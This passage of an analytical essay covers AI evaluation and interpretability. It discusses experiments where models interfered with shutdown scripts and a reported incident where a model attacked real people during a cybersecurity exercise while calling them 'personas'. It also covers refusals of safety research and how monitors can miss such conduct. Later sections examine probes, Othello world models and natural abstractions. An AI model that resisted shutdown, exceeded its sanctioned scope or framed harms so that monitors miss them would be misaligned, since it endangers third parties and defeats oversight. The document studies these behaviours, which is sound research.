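| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the maths is finished | 100% |

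The first row does not mean that Gemini fought shutdown 93% of the time. Most often it tried to hand in its answers early, save its results or read the relevant files. Palisade, by contrast, had counted only successful sabotage. Sometimes Gemini took no action at all because it thought that this was how to accept the shutdown, and the strict definition recorded this as non-compliance. (The clearer instructions corrected that misunderstanding as well as the order of priority, so the third row reflects two changes.)

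The last row is the best evidence against a general survival drive. An agent that wants to keep running should resist shutdown both before and after the maths, whereas one that wants to finish the maths has no reason to resist once it is done. Gemini complied every time, and so did o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs each. Both OpenAI models also stopped resisting when given the clearer instructions, even with the warning about replacement.

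In Palisade's own follow-up, clearer instructions reduced the interference, but some OpenAI models still interfered with shutdown even when the prompt put it above "literally any other instruction". When a milder prompt told Codex-mini to allow shutdown even if it had not finished, it still prevented shutdown in 47% of runs. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that Palisade's wording worked less well than theirs in their own test. This sensitivity to wording makes it hard to attribute the behaviour to a strong and stable drive, but also hard to make the behaviour safe by writing better prompts.

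Palisade also tested directly for a survival motive. When it told models that they would never run again after shutdown, every model it tested interfered more often. Changing "allow yourself to be shut down" to "allow the machine to be shut down" reduced interference by o3 but not by the other models. These results are consistent with a mild preference for survival that a clear order can override, but also with models recognising a familiar story about a doomed AI and acting it out. Palisade thought the models probably recognised the "never run again" version as fiction.

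Palisade's researchers later said they had never claimed that models had a general survival motive, and that they agreed with Nanda that something like a drive to complete tasks was largely responsible for the behaviour. The two sides therefore differed less than the labels suggested, but they still disagreed about whether clear instructions ended the behaviour in every model.

Researchers also disagree about how reassuring the task explanation is. Theorists have long predicted that agents with very different goals would have reason to stay switched on, because an agent that is off achieves nothing, a prediction called instrumental convergence. A model that disables a shutdown script to finish its maths fits this prediction, even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. Defenders of the milder reading reply that a goal a model takes from its instructions, which a user can override with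 a further instruction, is importantly different from one it carries from task to task. Both points seem right, and the term "self-preservation" obscures them because it can mean valuing survival for its own sake or as a means to something else.

Several results remain unexplained. Interference with shutdown increased when Palisade Research moved the instruction to allow it from the user's message to the developer's, although OpenAI trains its models to give developers priority. In February 2026, Palisade reported shutdown resistance in a robot controlled by a language model. Explicit instructions again reduced the behaviour in simulated trials but did not eliminate it.

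People outside the field tend to lose these distinctions. Representative Scott Perry cited Palisade at a US House hearing and said that the AI "has chosen on occasion to further its goals". A newer label is "peer preservation", which University of California researchers use for models acting to protect one another in experiments (Fortune, 2026). They suggest that the behaviour might come from a general aversion to harming other agents or from something like solidarity among AIs. Only the first explanation predicts that a model would protect a person too, but the label covers both.

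### "It thought this was only a simulation"

AISI used a similar method to test an explanation of Mythos 5's behavior in July 2026. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs of a cybersecurity exercise. In the most serious run, it described the people it was targeting as "personas".

If the simulation story is right, convincing the model that the target was real should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on to continue its long task. They replaced words such as "persona" and "sim", which misdescribed real people and real parts of the internet, with neutral ones. They then added as many as 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. In some runs they let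 the model carry on, with another AI system inventing the results of its actions so that nothing reached the internet. In others they asked it direct questions about the situation.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but the attack rate did not fall. With all 16 clarifications, the model continued the attack in every run. An explicit instruction not to attack had a much larger effect, though the model still attacked in three of 25 runs.

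A modified version of the simulation story could still be true, because the answers and the attacks came from separate runs, and a model's view of its situation might change while it works. When Järviniemi and colleagues questioned Mythos 5 after each step of its task, its answers increasingly described the target as simulated, although it had found no good evidence for this. So it may have "believed" in the simulation by the time it attacked. But a belief that grows as the attack proceeds is a poor explanation of why the attack began. Also, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about real-world harm.

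Järviniemi and colleagues prefer to call this "motivated reasoning", and suspect that the motive is to complete the task. They compiled 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about whether the target was real, all of which supported the view that it was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Anthropic models did. The one-sidedness of the list suggests a motive, but the target was real, so arguments that it was real were less likely to strike anyone as clearly invalid. A model with long experience of simulated exercises might also lean towards "simulated" without any motive. A better test would use a task that is easier to complete if the target is real.

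The Mythos 5 results resemble those of the shutdown experiments. Telling Gemini that a newer model would replace it made no difference once the priorities were clear, and telling Mythos 5 that its victim was real made no difference to its attacks. In both cases, instructions changed behaviour far more than information about the stakes did. "Pursues the task unless clearly forbidden" fits these results better than "wants to survive" or "thought it was a game", but it does not account for the three attacks that followed an explicit prohibition, or for Palisade's "never run again" result.

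The choice of question affected which other models looked inconsistent. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether an attack would harm a real person, six of the seven models in their main comparison often said yes and attacked anyway. When they asked only whether the target was real, the mismatch between answer and action was clear in just three. They also had to decide what counted as "continued attacking". They included preparing an attack, but not leaving an earlier harmful action in place, which models typically did when they did not continue.

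Models also sometimes describe real work as a simulation. OpenAI found such statements in 0.76% of its internal traffic. The replays were simulations, though, and models sometimes detected this, so Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the replays.

### What a fixed list can register

Nobody could read all these runs closely, so AISI used an AI judge, Claude Opus 5, to classify them. Such a judge usually works from a rubric, a fixed list of behaviours with rules for scoring each one. A rubric lets researchers weigh a striking anecdote against all the runs in which nothing striking happened, as Terrace did when he counted Nim's signs. It also lets them compare models on the same terms.

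In a wider evaluation of 100 simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues recorded how far each model went towards an attack on someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 reached the last stage in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 never reached it, so on that item they look equally safe. But when the researchers examined the models' reasoning, they found that Opus 5.5 mainly gave up because an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mainly gave up because of practical obstacles. A list that records only completed attacks would merge a model that declines with one that gets stuck, and the second might attack if the task were easier. (Even the first group is hard to interpret, because newer Anthropic models more often suspected an alignment test.)

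Loosely worded items can group different behaviours together. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two Claude models frequently refused to take part in the research. An item such as "hindered safety research" would cover both open refusal and secret sabotage, even though a supervisor can see a refusal and respond to it.

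Scores cannot reflect a feature that researchers left off their list. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) had two trained coders examine 11 benchmarks for eight features that matter when people use AI systems. None of the benchmarks scored whether a model's answer helps the user to check it, so a model could become much worse at this without its scores falling. How researchers built a benchmark affected its coverage more than where its data came from. Chatbot Arena covered four of the eight features at least partly, but Arena-Hard, which consists of prompts filtered from Chatbot Arena, covered only one.

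Vishwarupe and colleagues had to use their own fixed list of features, which they defined before coding began. They scored each feature as absent, partial or substantive, which they admit loses nuance. The coders agreed on 92% of the scores. High agreement shows that people, or AI judges, apply the labels in the same way, but they could agree just as well on a label that doesn't match the distinctions a model makes. AISI's list of 15 bad arguments has a similar limit, because it came from arguments the researchers had already seen in the models' answers. A future model that justified an attack with an argument not on the list would seem to reason better.

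An AI judge can also adopt the vocabulary of the model it judges. Anthropic concluded that one of its monitors would probably have missed an earlier incident because the model's reasoning presented its actions as legitimate. A monitor instructed to flag "knowingly harms a third party" may find nothing in a transcript that calls the third party a persona. Adding an item for unsupported claims that a target is simulated would help here, but someone first had to read the transcripts and notice the pattern. AISI is sharing the July transcripts with METR, an independent evaluation organisation, which can then classify the same behaviour in different words.

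## Does looking inside the model remove the dependence on vocabulary?

Terrace could film Nim's hands but could not observe his thoughts. Researchers who study a neural network can read every number it computes and change any of them to see what happens, which gives them evidence that no transcript contains. But the numbers are unlabeled, so someone still has to propose what they stand for.

### Where a probe gets its labels

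Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the corridor agent registers where the coin is. She runs 1,000 episodes with the coin at a random end and saves the activation at one layer just before the agent's first step. She labels each activation "left" or "right" by the coin's position, trains a probe on 800 of them and tests it on the other 200. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "right" if the total is above zero. Training adjusts the weights so that the outputs match her labels as often as possible.

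The auditor chooses the labels used to train the probe. If the coin had never moved from the right-hand end, probes for "close to the coin" and "close to the right-hand end" would have used the same labels. Even with well-chosen labels, a high score shows only that the property can be worked out from the activation. An agent that sees the whole corridor may carry information about the coin through its network and never act on it, so the auditor could get a perfect probe for the coin's position from an agent that always goes right.

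A flexible probe can also learn part of the task itself rather than read the answer from the model's activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this using ELMo, an early language model, and probes that gave each word in a sentence one of 45 parts of speech. A probe could do well by recognising the word "walk" and remembering that it is usually a verb, even if the activation contained nothing about grammar. Hewitt and Liang therefore built a control task, in which each word gets one of the 45 labels at random and keeps it wherever it appears. A probe can learn these random labels only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang called the gap between a probe's scores on the real task and the control task its selectivity.

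| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Non-linear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Non-linear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good on the real task, but the large non-linear one could learn almost any labelling of the words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. The check also changed a comparison of how well ELMo's layers represent parts of speech. Linear probes scored slightly higher on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), so which layer is better depends on the measure.

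*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for not resembling natural language, since they require "love" to be always a noun or always a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random labels drops substantially when the probe reads an untrained network, so the control score depends on the network as well as the probe. Researchers still use control tasks, for instance in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025). The tasks guard against memorising, but not against a label that is orderly and wrong. For example, if the coin never moved, a probe for "close to the coin" would pass easily even if that label were wrong.

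Researchers test whether a network uses a property by changing the activation so that the probe's reading changes, running the rest of the network, and checking whether the output changes to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adapt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for saying that an activation represents something. In the corridor, the activation must carry information about the coin's position, removing that information must make the agent worse at its task, and inserting the pattern for "left" when the coin is on the right must tend to send the agent the wrong way. An agent that always goes right could meet the first condition but not the other two.

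### Black and white, or mine and yours

The best-known case of researchers relabelling a network's contents concerns Othello, a game on an eight-by-eight board. Players take turns placing black or white discs, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data listed only the squares played, such as A4, and did not include the board or the rules. After training, the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

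Li and colleagues tested whether the network represented the board by training probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20%, not much better than the 27% on an untrained network. Non-linear probes lowered it to 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board in an essentially non-linear way.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same network but labeled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). The table gives the best accuracy each kind of probe reached at any layer in their comparison.

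| Labels | Probe | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 75.0% |
| Black, white, empty | Non-linear | 98.7% |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 99.6% |

The labels made such a difference because a linear probe cannot work out a disc's colour from whether it is mine or yours and whose turn it is. For a square with a disc on it, let m be +1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let t be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when m × t = +1 and white when m × t = −1. A linear probe given m and t can compute only am + bt + d, where a, b and d are fixed numbers. This total must be positive for black, which means when m and t are both +1 and when both are −1. Adding the totals for those two cases gives 2d, so d must be positive. The total must be negative for white, which means in the two cases where m and t differ. Adding those totals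 also gives 2d, so d would have to be negative as well, which is impossible.

Such a probe can still identify empty squares. Li and colleagues report that about 53% of squares are empty, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc at random would be right about 76% of the time. The linear colour probes scored close to this, which suggests that they had learned very little about colour.

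Nanda and colleagues then tested whether the network used the directions they had found. In 1,000 positions, they added the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations at each layer to flip one disc, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 2.72 errors without the edit and 0.10 with it.

"Black" and "mine" are related much as "green" and "grue" are. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can define either in terms of the other, so the two sets of labels carry the same information. But there is a reason to prefer "mine", because the network handles a black disc differently depending on whose turn it is and handles "my" discs in much the same way whichever colour they are. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads, the components that gather information from earlier moves, that attended only to "my" moves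 or only to the opponent's, and so switched between odd and even turns. Distinguishing discs this way makes sense because, as *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out, whether a move is legal depends only on which discs belong to the player making it and which belong to the opponent.

The result doesn't make the colour labels false. Li and colleagues' non-linear probe recovered colours almost perfectly, and edits based on it left only 0.12 errors in the same test, so someone could have used either vocabulary to control the network. The colour labels did, however, misdescribe the form of the representation.

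The preference for "mine" also depends on treating linear readings as the natural ones. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes gravitational force and contains a unit equal to the square of the distance between two objects. A researcher looking for distance would call this representation non-linear, while one who started from Newton's law, which uses the square, would call it linear. They conclude that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder". That seems too strong for Othello. Each layer of a network begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so later layers can more easily use a property that a weighted sum recovers. This is a reason to expect linear representations, though it doesn't guarantee them.

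The failed probes did not suggest better labels. Somebody had to think of "mine" and "yours", which seem obvious only in hindsight. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find features without naming them first. The board state also may not fully explain how the network finds legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that the network also tracks which discs have just changed colour. From about the middle of the game, it often finds the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it represents the full board correctly, so it may use a shortcut that nobody has named.

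Li and colleagues trained their main network to make legal moves, not to win, so most of this concerns how it represents the board and is little evidence about goals. Their comparison with a second network, trained on championship games in which people were trying to win, is more relevant. For each network, they altered one square at a time in its internal board and measured how much this changed the probability of the predicted move. In the main network, which was trained on random games, almost the only squares that mattered were the ones that made the move legal, while many more squares mattered in the championship network. Li and colleagues suggest that an experienced player could guess from the main network's pattern what it was trained to do. They made these edits using the colour labels, so a rough difference in purpose can show up even in a vocabulary that fits badly.

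Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that they learned very similar board features, so these features do not seem to be specific to one network.

### A key that opens nothing

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues applied probes to an agent with an explicit goal. The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. They gave it a text map of a grid showing walls, the agent's position and a square marked G, and told it to reach G in as few steps as possible. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floors to mazes. The agent made more mistakes on larger and more cluttered grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference.

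They then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached G in every run. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of the moves that were not on a shortest route to G, 75% went towards the key. In another test with two equally short routes, one of which led over a useless key, the agent picked up the key in 67% of runs.

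Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned from its training text that keys lead to progress in games. But the prompt itself may have made the key seem relevant, because it included the rule that keys unlock doors, instructions for picking one up and an update at each step on whether the agent was carrying one. The 75% also describes a small number of mistakes, since about 97% of the agent's moves in that test were optimal, and an aimless wrong move might head towards the key perhaps half the time. Still, "seeks G" does not describe this agent completely, and an auditor who recorded only whether it reached G would have seen a 99% success rate.

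Arghal and colleagues trained probes to test how the agent represented the grid, using activations from just before and just after the model wrote out its reasoning. Given an activation and the coordinates of one square, a probe predicted what was in that square, and repeating this for every square produced a map. A non-linear probe got 75% of squares right before the reasoning and 60% afterwards. Another decoder, trained to predict the agent's next moves, got the next move right 41.5% of the time before the reasoning and 66.5% afterwards, where guessing would give 25%. Arghal and colleagues infer that reasoning shifts the model from a broad representation of the grid towards the next action. This is plausible, but the model has usually written down its chosen move by the end of its reasoning, so the later activations may partly reflect that text.

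The researchers fixed the probe's five possible answers in advance: agent, goal, wall, open floor and padding (filler for grids smaller than 15 by 15). None stands for a key, so the map could not have shown whether the agent treated the key partly as it treated G, which is the question its behaviour raises. "Goal" here means only the square marked G. A probe that finds this square shows that the agent has registered a symbol in its instructions, which it could do even while heading somewhere else.

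Arghal and colleagues checked whether the agent's moves made sense on the decoded map. Averaged over the grid sizes, 82.5% of moves were optimal on that map, as were 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid. They suggest that many failures came from an imprecise picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. But the decoded map is at best a rough version of whatever guides the agent. The real grid accounted for the agent's behaviour slightly better overall, with 87% of moves optimal, and moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the real grid between 61% and 87% of the time, depending on the grid's size.

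A linear probe scored only 39%, which they take as a sign that the model stores the map non-linearly. This inference is weak because the probe could only add a contribution from the activation to one from the coordinates. Moving one square to the right therefore had the same effect whatever the activation was, so the probe could not place the goal in different spots for different grids. The Othello probes avoided this by having separate weights for each square. The decoder's limits may explain the failure here, as they may for Rajcic and Søgaard's attempt to classify networks by their raw weights. The Othello case is also a reason to try other labels, such as "the goal is above me", before concluding that the representation is non-linear.

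Arghal and colleagues replaced activations from one grid with activations from another in which the agent or the goal was elsewhere, so that the best move was different. Replacing them at a single layer did not change the agent's move in any of 456 trials, even where the probes had worked. Replacing them at all layers together, at the tokens that described the grid, did change the move. But that comes close to showing the model a different grid, so it reveals little about which internal property mattered. Researchers can read the map, but they have not yet shown that the agent uses it to choose its moves.

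### Matching a network to an algorithm

A probe tests one label at a time, while causal abstraction tests a whole explanation by checking whether interventions on a network have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on a simpler algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a task with four inputs, grouped into a left pair and a right pair. The network must output "yes" when the inputs match within both pairs or within neither. One candidate algorithm computes two intermediate variables, L ("the left pair match") and R ("the right pair match"), and outputs "yes" when L and R have the same value.

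For the inputs A, A, B, C, L is true and R is false, so the answer is "no". For D, E, F, F, L is false and R is true, so the answer is also "no". If the algorithm runs on the first set of inputs but L is replaced with its value from the second, both variables are false and the answer becomes "yes". To test the network, a researcher picks the part of its activation that is supposed to hold L, copies that part from the second run into the first and looks at the output. A "yes" is good evidence, because neither run would have produced it alone. The network's interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which its output matches the algorithm's.

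Someone has to decide which part of the activation holds L. The strictest rule requires L to sit in particular units of the network. A looser rule allows weighted sums of units, as a linear probe does. The loosest allows any reversible transformation of the activation, however complicated.

Sutter and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, the loosest version makes the test uninformative, because for any algorithm that solves the task, some mapping makes it match the network perfectly. The assumptions are that the possible inputs can be listed; that different inputs always produce different activations at every layer; that at every layer, some activation would lead to each possible output; that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order; and that the network gives correct answers on the task. Roughly, if every activation identifies its input exactly,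 a sufficiently complicated mapping can compute what the algorithm would output after a swap and select an activation that makes the network output the same thing.

The theorem covers only algorithms that give the same answers as the network in ordinary use, so moving the coin would still refute "seeks the coin" for an agent that always goes right. But the reason for looking inside the model was to choose between explanations that predict the same behaviour, and an unrestricted mapping provides no way to do that.

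Sutter and colleagues went further than the theorem with experiments on Pythia, a series of language models. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm they tested has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. With a flexible non-linear mapping, the algorithm matched every untrained model they tried with 100% accuracy. Untrained models cannot do the task, so the algorithm must have come from the mapping.

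Allowing only linear mappings removes most of this freedom. On the name task, linear mappings came close to a perfect match only once the largest model had finished training, roughly in step with its ability to do the task. On the equality task, the linear match got much worse in the network's third layer, from which a researcher might infer where the network stops using L and R. With non-linear mappings, this difference between layers disappeared.

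Restricting the mapping to linear functions assumes that networks store the relevant properties linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some networks store some properties in other ways, which a linear test would miss. They lean towards the linear reading of their results but say they cannot formally justify it. Even linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that the mapping can itself still learn part of the task.

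Testing on new data is another safeguard. Sutter and colleagues trained a mapping on sentences with one set of names. It worked on new sentences with the same names but failed on sentences with different names. The theorem guarantees that a perfect mapping exists, but not that anyone can learn one from limited examples that also works on new data. Generalisation is therefore a useful test of a mapping, as it is of a goal hypothesis, though the researcher must again choose which differences count as new.

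### Thousands of explanations for one small network

In simple enough networks, researchers can list and count the competing explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute "exclusive or", which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Several different sets of intermediate steps produce the same outputs. One way is to check whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then output 1 if only the first check is true. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then output 1 if either check is true.

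Méloux and colleagues first used the common strategy of finding a part of the network that does the job and then interpreting it. They found 85 such parts, or circuits, each of which gave perfect answers without the rest of the network. Each circuit had on average about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of simple logical operations, for a total of 45,543. They also tried the reverse, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. They tested only two algorithms by hand and found 159 ways to match them to the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

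These totals overstate the disagreement about what the network computes, because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. "Exclusive or" also has only four combinations of inputs, which leaves few cases that could distinguish one explanation from another. But the problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

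Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, although the effect levelled off after about four tasks. This gives some hope for language models, which have to do many things with the same units. But nobody can list every explanation of a language model, so it is uncertain how far the problem of multiple explanations extends to them. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models needs to show why.

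### Ranking the explanations

One reply is that some explanations can be better than others even when many fit. Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data, preferring those that are simple, describe what is really going on and are useful in practice. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend this view for neural networks. They distinguish an explanation that only matches a network's outputs from one whose intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. They call the second property explanatory faithfulness, and they think each network has a single ideal explanation for researchers to approach.

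Simplicity depends on a choice of language here, just as it did for the emeralds. Méloux and colleagues built their algorithms from "and", "or" and "not". If "exclusive or" were also a basic operation, the shortest explanation of their network would be a single step that explained nothing. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion paper to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's, distinguishes three measures of simplicity and accepts that they may rank explanations differently. Méloux and colleagues report that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that anyone should reject a quite different explanation because it needs one more unit.

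Simplicity can still be a reason to prefer a vocabulary once that vocabulary has independent support. The rule for a legal Othello move is shorter in terms of "mine" and "yours" than in terms of black and white, because the black-and-white version needs a separate clause for each player's turn. The network's activations also fit "mine" and "yours" better, so in this case the shorter description is also the better guide to the network.

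Faithfulness is harder to dismiss as a matter of taste, because it concerns what happens inside the network. But measuring it requires a mapping between the explanation's steps, which are statements such as "this disc is mine", and the network's steps, which are lists of numbers. Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that a permissive enough mapping will make rival explanations look equally faithful. Once a researcher has fixed the kind of mapping and the test cases, though, she can't control the score. For example, linear probes for black and white failed even though Li and colleagues would presumably have preferred them to succeed.

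Usefulness depends on what someone wants to do. A researcher could edit the Othello network's board using either set of labels. Arghal and colleagues' map helps show whether their agent has registered where G is, but even if every square were correct, it wouldn't help an auditor who wanted to know about the key. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this kind of dependence. They say the best explanation varies with the concepts an interpreter starts with and with the explanation's purpose, which could be a rough intervention or a guarantee of safety.

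The ranking therefore depends on a vocabulary, but to different degrees, and it works best for comparing vocabularies under fixed conditions. Nanda and colleagues' result is persuasive because they kept the network and the type of probe the same and changed only the labels. That comparison still required someone to think of the labels "mine" and "yours" first.

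## Should we expect people and AI agents to use the same categories?

Any human player could have suggested the labels that fitted the Othello network, "mine" and "yours". If that case is typical, an auditor's everyday words are a good first guess at the distinctions an agent makes, and she will mostly need to correct details. She has little reason to start from human words if the match was luck.

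Wentworth (2021), in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, gave a reason to expect people and AI agents to use the same categories. His hypothesis has two parts. The first is that, for most things, a short summary contains everything that matters for predicting events far away from them. An apple has about 10²⁵ degrees of freedom at the level of atoms, as *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* points out, but a handful of variables such as its position and momentum often suffice. The second is that people and AI systems of many designs will arrive at roughly the same summaries. He thought this would make it much easier to align AI with human interests, because AI systems would learn the concepts people care about anyway.

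This is close to saying that the summaries are natural kinds, but it adds a testable prediction about learners. *Natural Abstractions*, a critical review of the research programme, separates that prediction from the mathematics meant to explain it. Learners might converge for some other reason, and the theorems might be correct but apply to very little.

### Natural latents

A latent variable is one that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call a latent natural if it meets two conditions. For observations in two parts, X₁ and X₂, and a latent Λ, these are:

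P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The first condition, mediation, means the parts are independent once you know the latent, so learning one part doesn't help you predict the other. The second, redundancy, means you can work out the latent from either part alone. In practice both hold only approximately. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* describes a weaker form of redundancy, used in earlier versions of the theory, which requires that you can work out the latent when any one part is left out.

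If you flip a coin 1,000 times without knowing its bias, which could be anything from 0 to 1, the flips carry information about each other. After one head, the chance that the next flip is a head rises from 1/2 to 2/3, because the coin probably favours heads. But if you know that the bias is 0.7, the chance is 0.7 whatever the earlier flips were, so the bias meets the first condition.

It also meets the weaker form of the second. If 700 of the flips are heads, the natural estimate of the bias is 0.700, and leaving out any one flip changes it only to 0.6997 or 0.7007. It fails the stronger form, since a single flip gives very little information about the bias. Treating the first 500 flips as one part and the last 500 as the other fixes this, because each half gives an estimate that is typically within about 0.02 of the truth. Temperature works the same way for a bucket of water that has settled,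 where a thermometer gives the same reading wherever you put it.

No finite number of flips reveals the exact bias, so Wentworth and Lorell's worked calculation uses a cruder quantity, whether most of the flips in a batch were heads. With two batches of 1,000 flips of the same coin, the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority side in the first, compared with one bit for a fair toss. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins with a bias close to a half. Their main theorem then implies that any variable that makes the two batches independent must leave no more than about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

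### What the translation theorem guarantees

Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latents. They prove that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

Bob's latent makes the two parts, X₁ and X₂, independent, so it must contain all the information they share. Alice can recover her latent from either part alone, so it is shared information, and Bob's latent must determine it. This recoverability is also necessary if Alice's latent is to be a function of whatever such latent Bob chooses. Bob could choose X₁ itself, because the parts are independent given X₁, and Alice's latent would then have to be recoverable from X₁ alone. The same applies to X₂.

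This requires little of Bob, which matters to an auditor. If his latent is a complete record of the first 500 flips, Alice's estimate of the bias is a function of it, but Bob has no separate idea of bias and may never act on one. Like a successful probe, the result guarantees that the information is present, but the translation may not be simple. The two latents determine each other only if Bob's is natural too.

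The conditions have an advantage over the measures of simplicity that could not separate "green" from "grue", because they do not depend on what anyone calls the observations. Someone who recorded each emerald as grue or bleen, and knew when it was examined, would find the same natural latents as everyone else. But people who expect different colours after time t do not make the same predictions, so the theorem does not apply to them. Goodman's riddle therefore remains, since the theorem applies only if Alice and Bob have already solved it in the same way.

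That assumption of identical predictions is also the one an advanced AI system is most likely to break, since it may predict much better than people do. The conditions on the latents can hold approximately without much harm. But in an online discussion of *Natural Latents*, a reader who asked about agents that only roughly agree was told that the theorems are not always robust to this, although another version of the theory may avoid the problem.

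Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide the world into parts. Suppose the odd-numbered flips come from one coin and the even-numbered flips from another, with unrelated biases. Someone who compares the first half of the record with the second will find both biases, because each half contains evidence about each coin. If she compares the odd flips with the even ones instead, she will find nothing in common and have no use for either bias. An auditor faces the same choice with an agent's behaviour. If she treats each conversation as a part, she will look for whatever persists between conversations, but if she treats each step as a part, she may find only what the agent was doing at the time.

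Many sets of observations have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if the parts of the observations are independent apart from some quantity on which they always agree. The theorem also doesn't help the auditors distinguish "where the coin is" from "where the right-hand end is" in the training corridor. The two are always the same place there, so they correctly count as the same latent under the theorem.

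### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) covers many latents at once. The introduction *Condensation* describes an information desk where visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list. The clerks keep the answers in notebooks and tag each notebook with the questions it helps to answer. For each visitor, they must fetch every notebook tagged with any of that visitor's questions, and they aim to fetch as little text as possible.

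Suppose fluid mechanics and population dynamics each take 10 pages to explain, plus the same 5 pages on differential equations. If both notebooks include those 5 pages, the clerks need 30 pages to answer a visitor who asks about both subjects. If the 5 pages are in a separate notebook, they need 25, and a visitor with one question still needs only 15. So an efficient desk keeps a notebook on differential equations, although nobody asked about them. Eisenstat proved that two people who organise the same answers nearly as well as possible end up with approximately equivalent sets of latents. *A Summary of Condensation* derives the agreement between two natural latents as a special case.

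Somebody still has to supply the list of questions, and *Condensation* acknowledges that dividing observations into variables is "already putting a conceptual frame on them". As with a list of reward features, whatever the list leaves out may be missing from the result. The theory is also not yet ready for real data. *Research Directions in Condensation* works through an example with biased dice and calls for less artificial ones. Even a picture of a tree is difficult, because the shapes of the whole tree and a branch are not different enough in scale for the tidiest version of the theorem to apply.

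We should not expect to be able to read off a language model's concepts by applying either theory to it. In the discussion of *Natural Latents*, one of its two authors wrote that anyone trying to apply the work directly to such models is probably "very deeply confused".

### Do trained models converge?

The best-known evidence for convergence comes from Huh and colleagues (2024). They suggested that as neural networks grow and learn from more data, their representations approach a shared model of reality, whether they learn from text, images or sound. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis.

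To test this, they took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly. For its caption, they found the ten others that a language model represented most similarly. They then counted how many picture-caption pairs appeared in both sets of ten. The overlap was larger for more capable language models.

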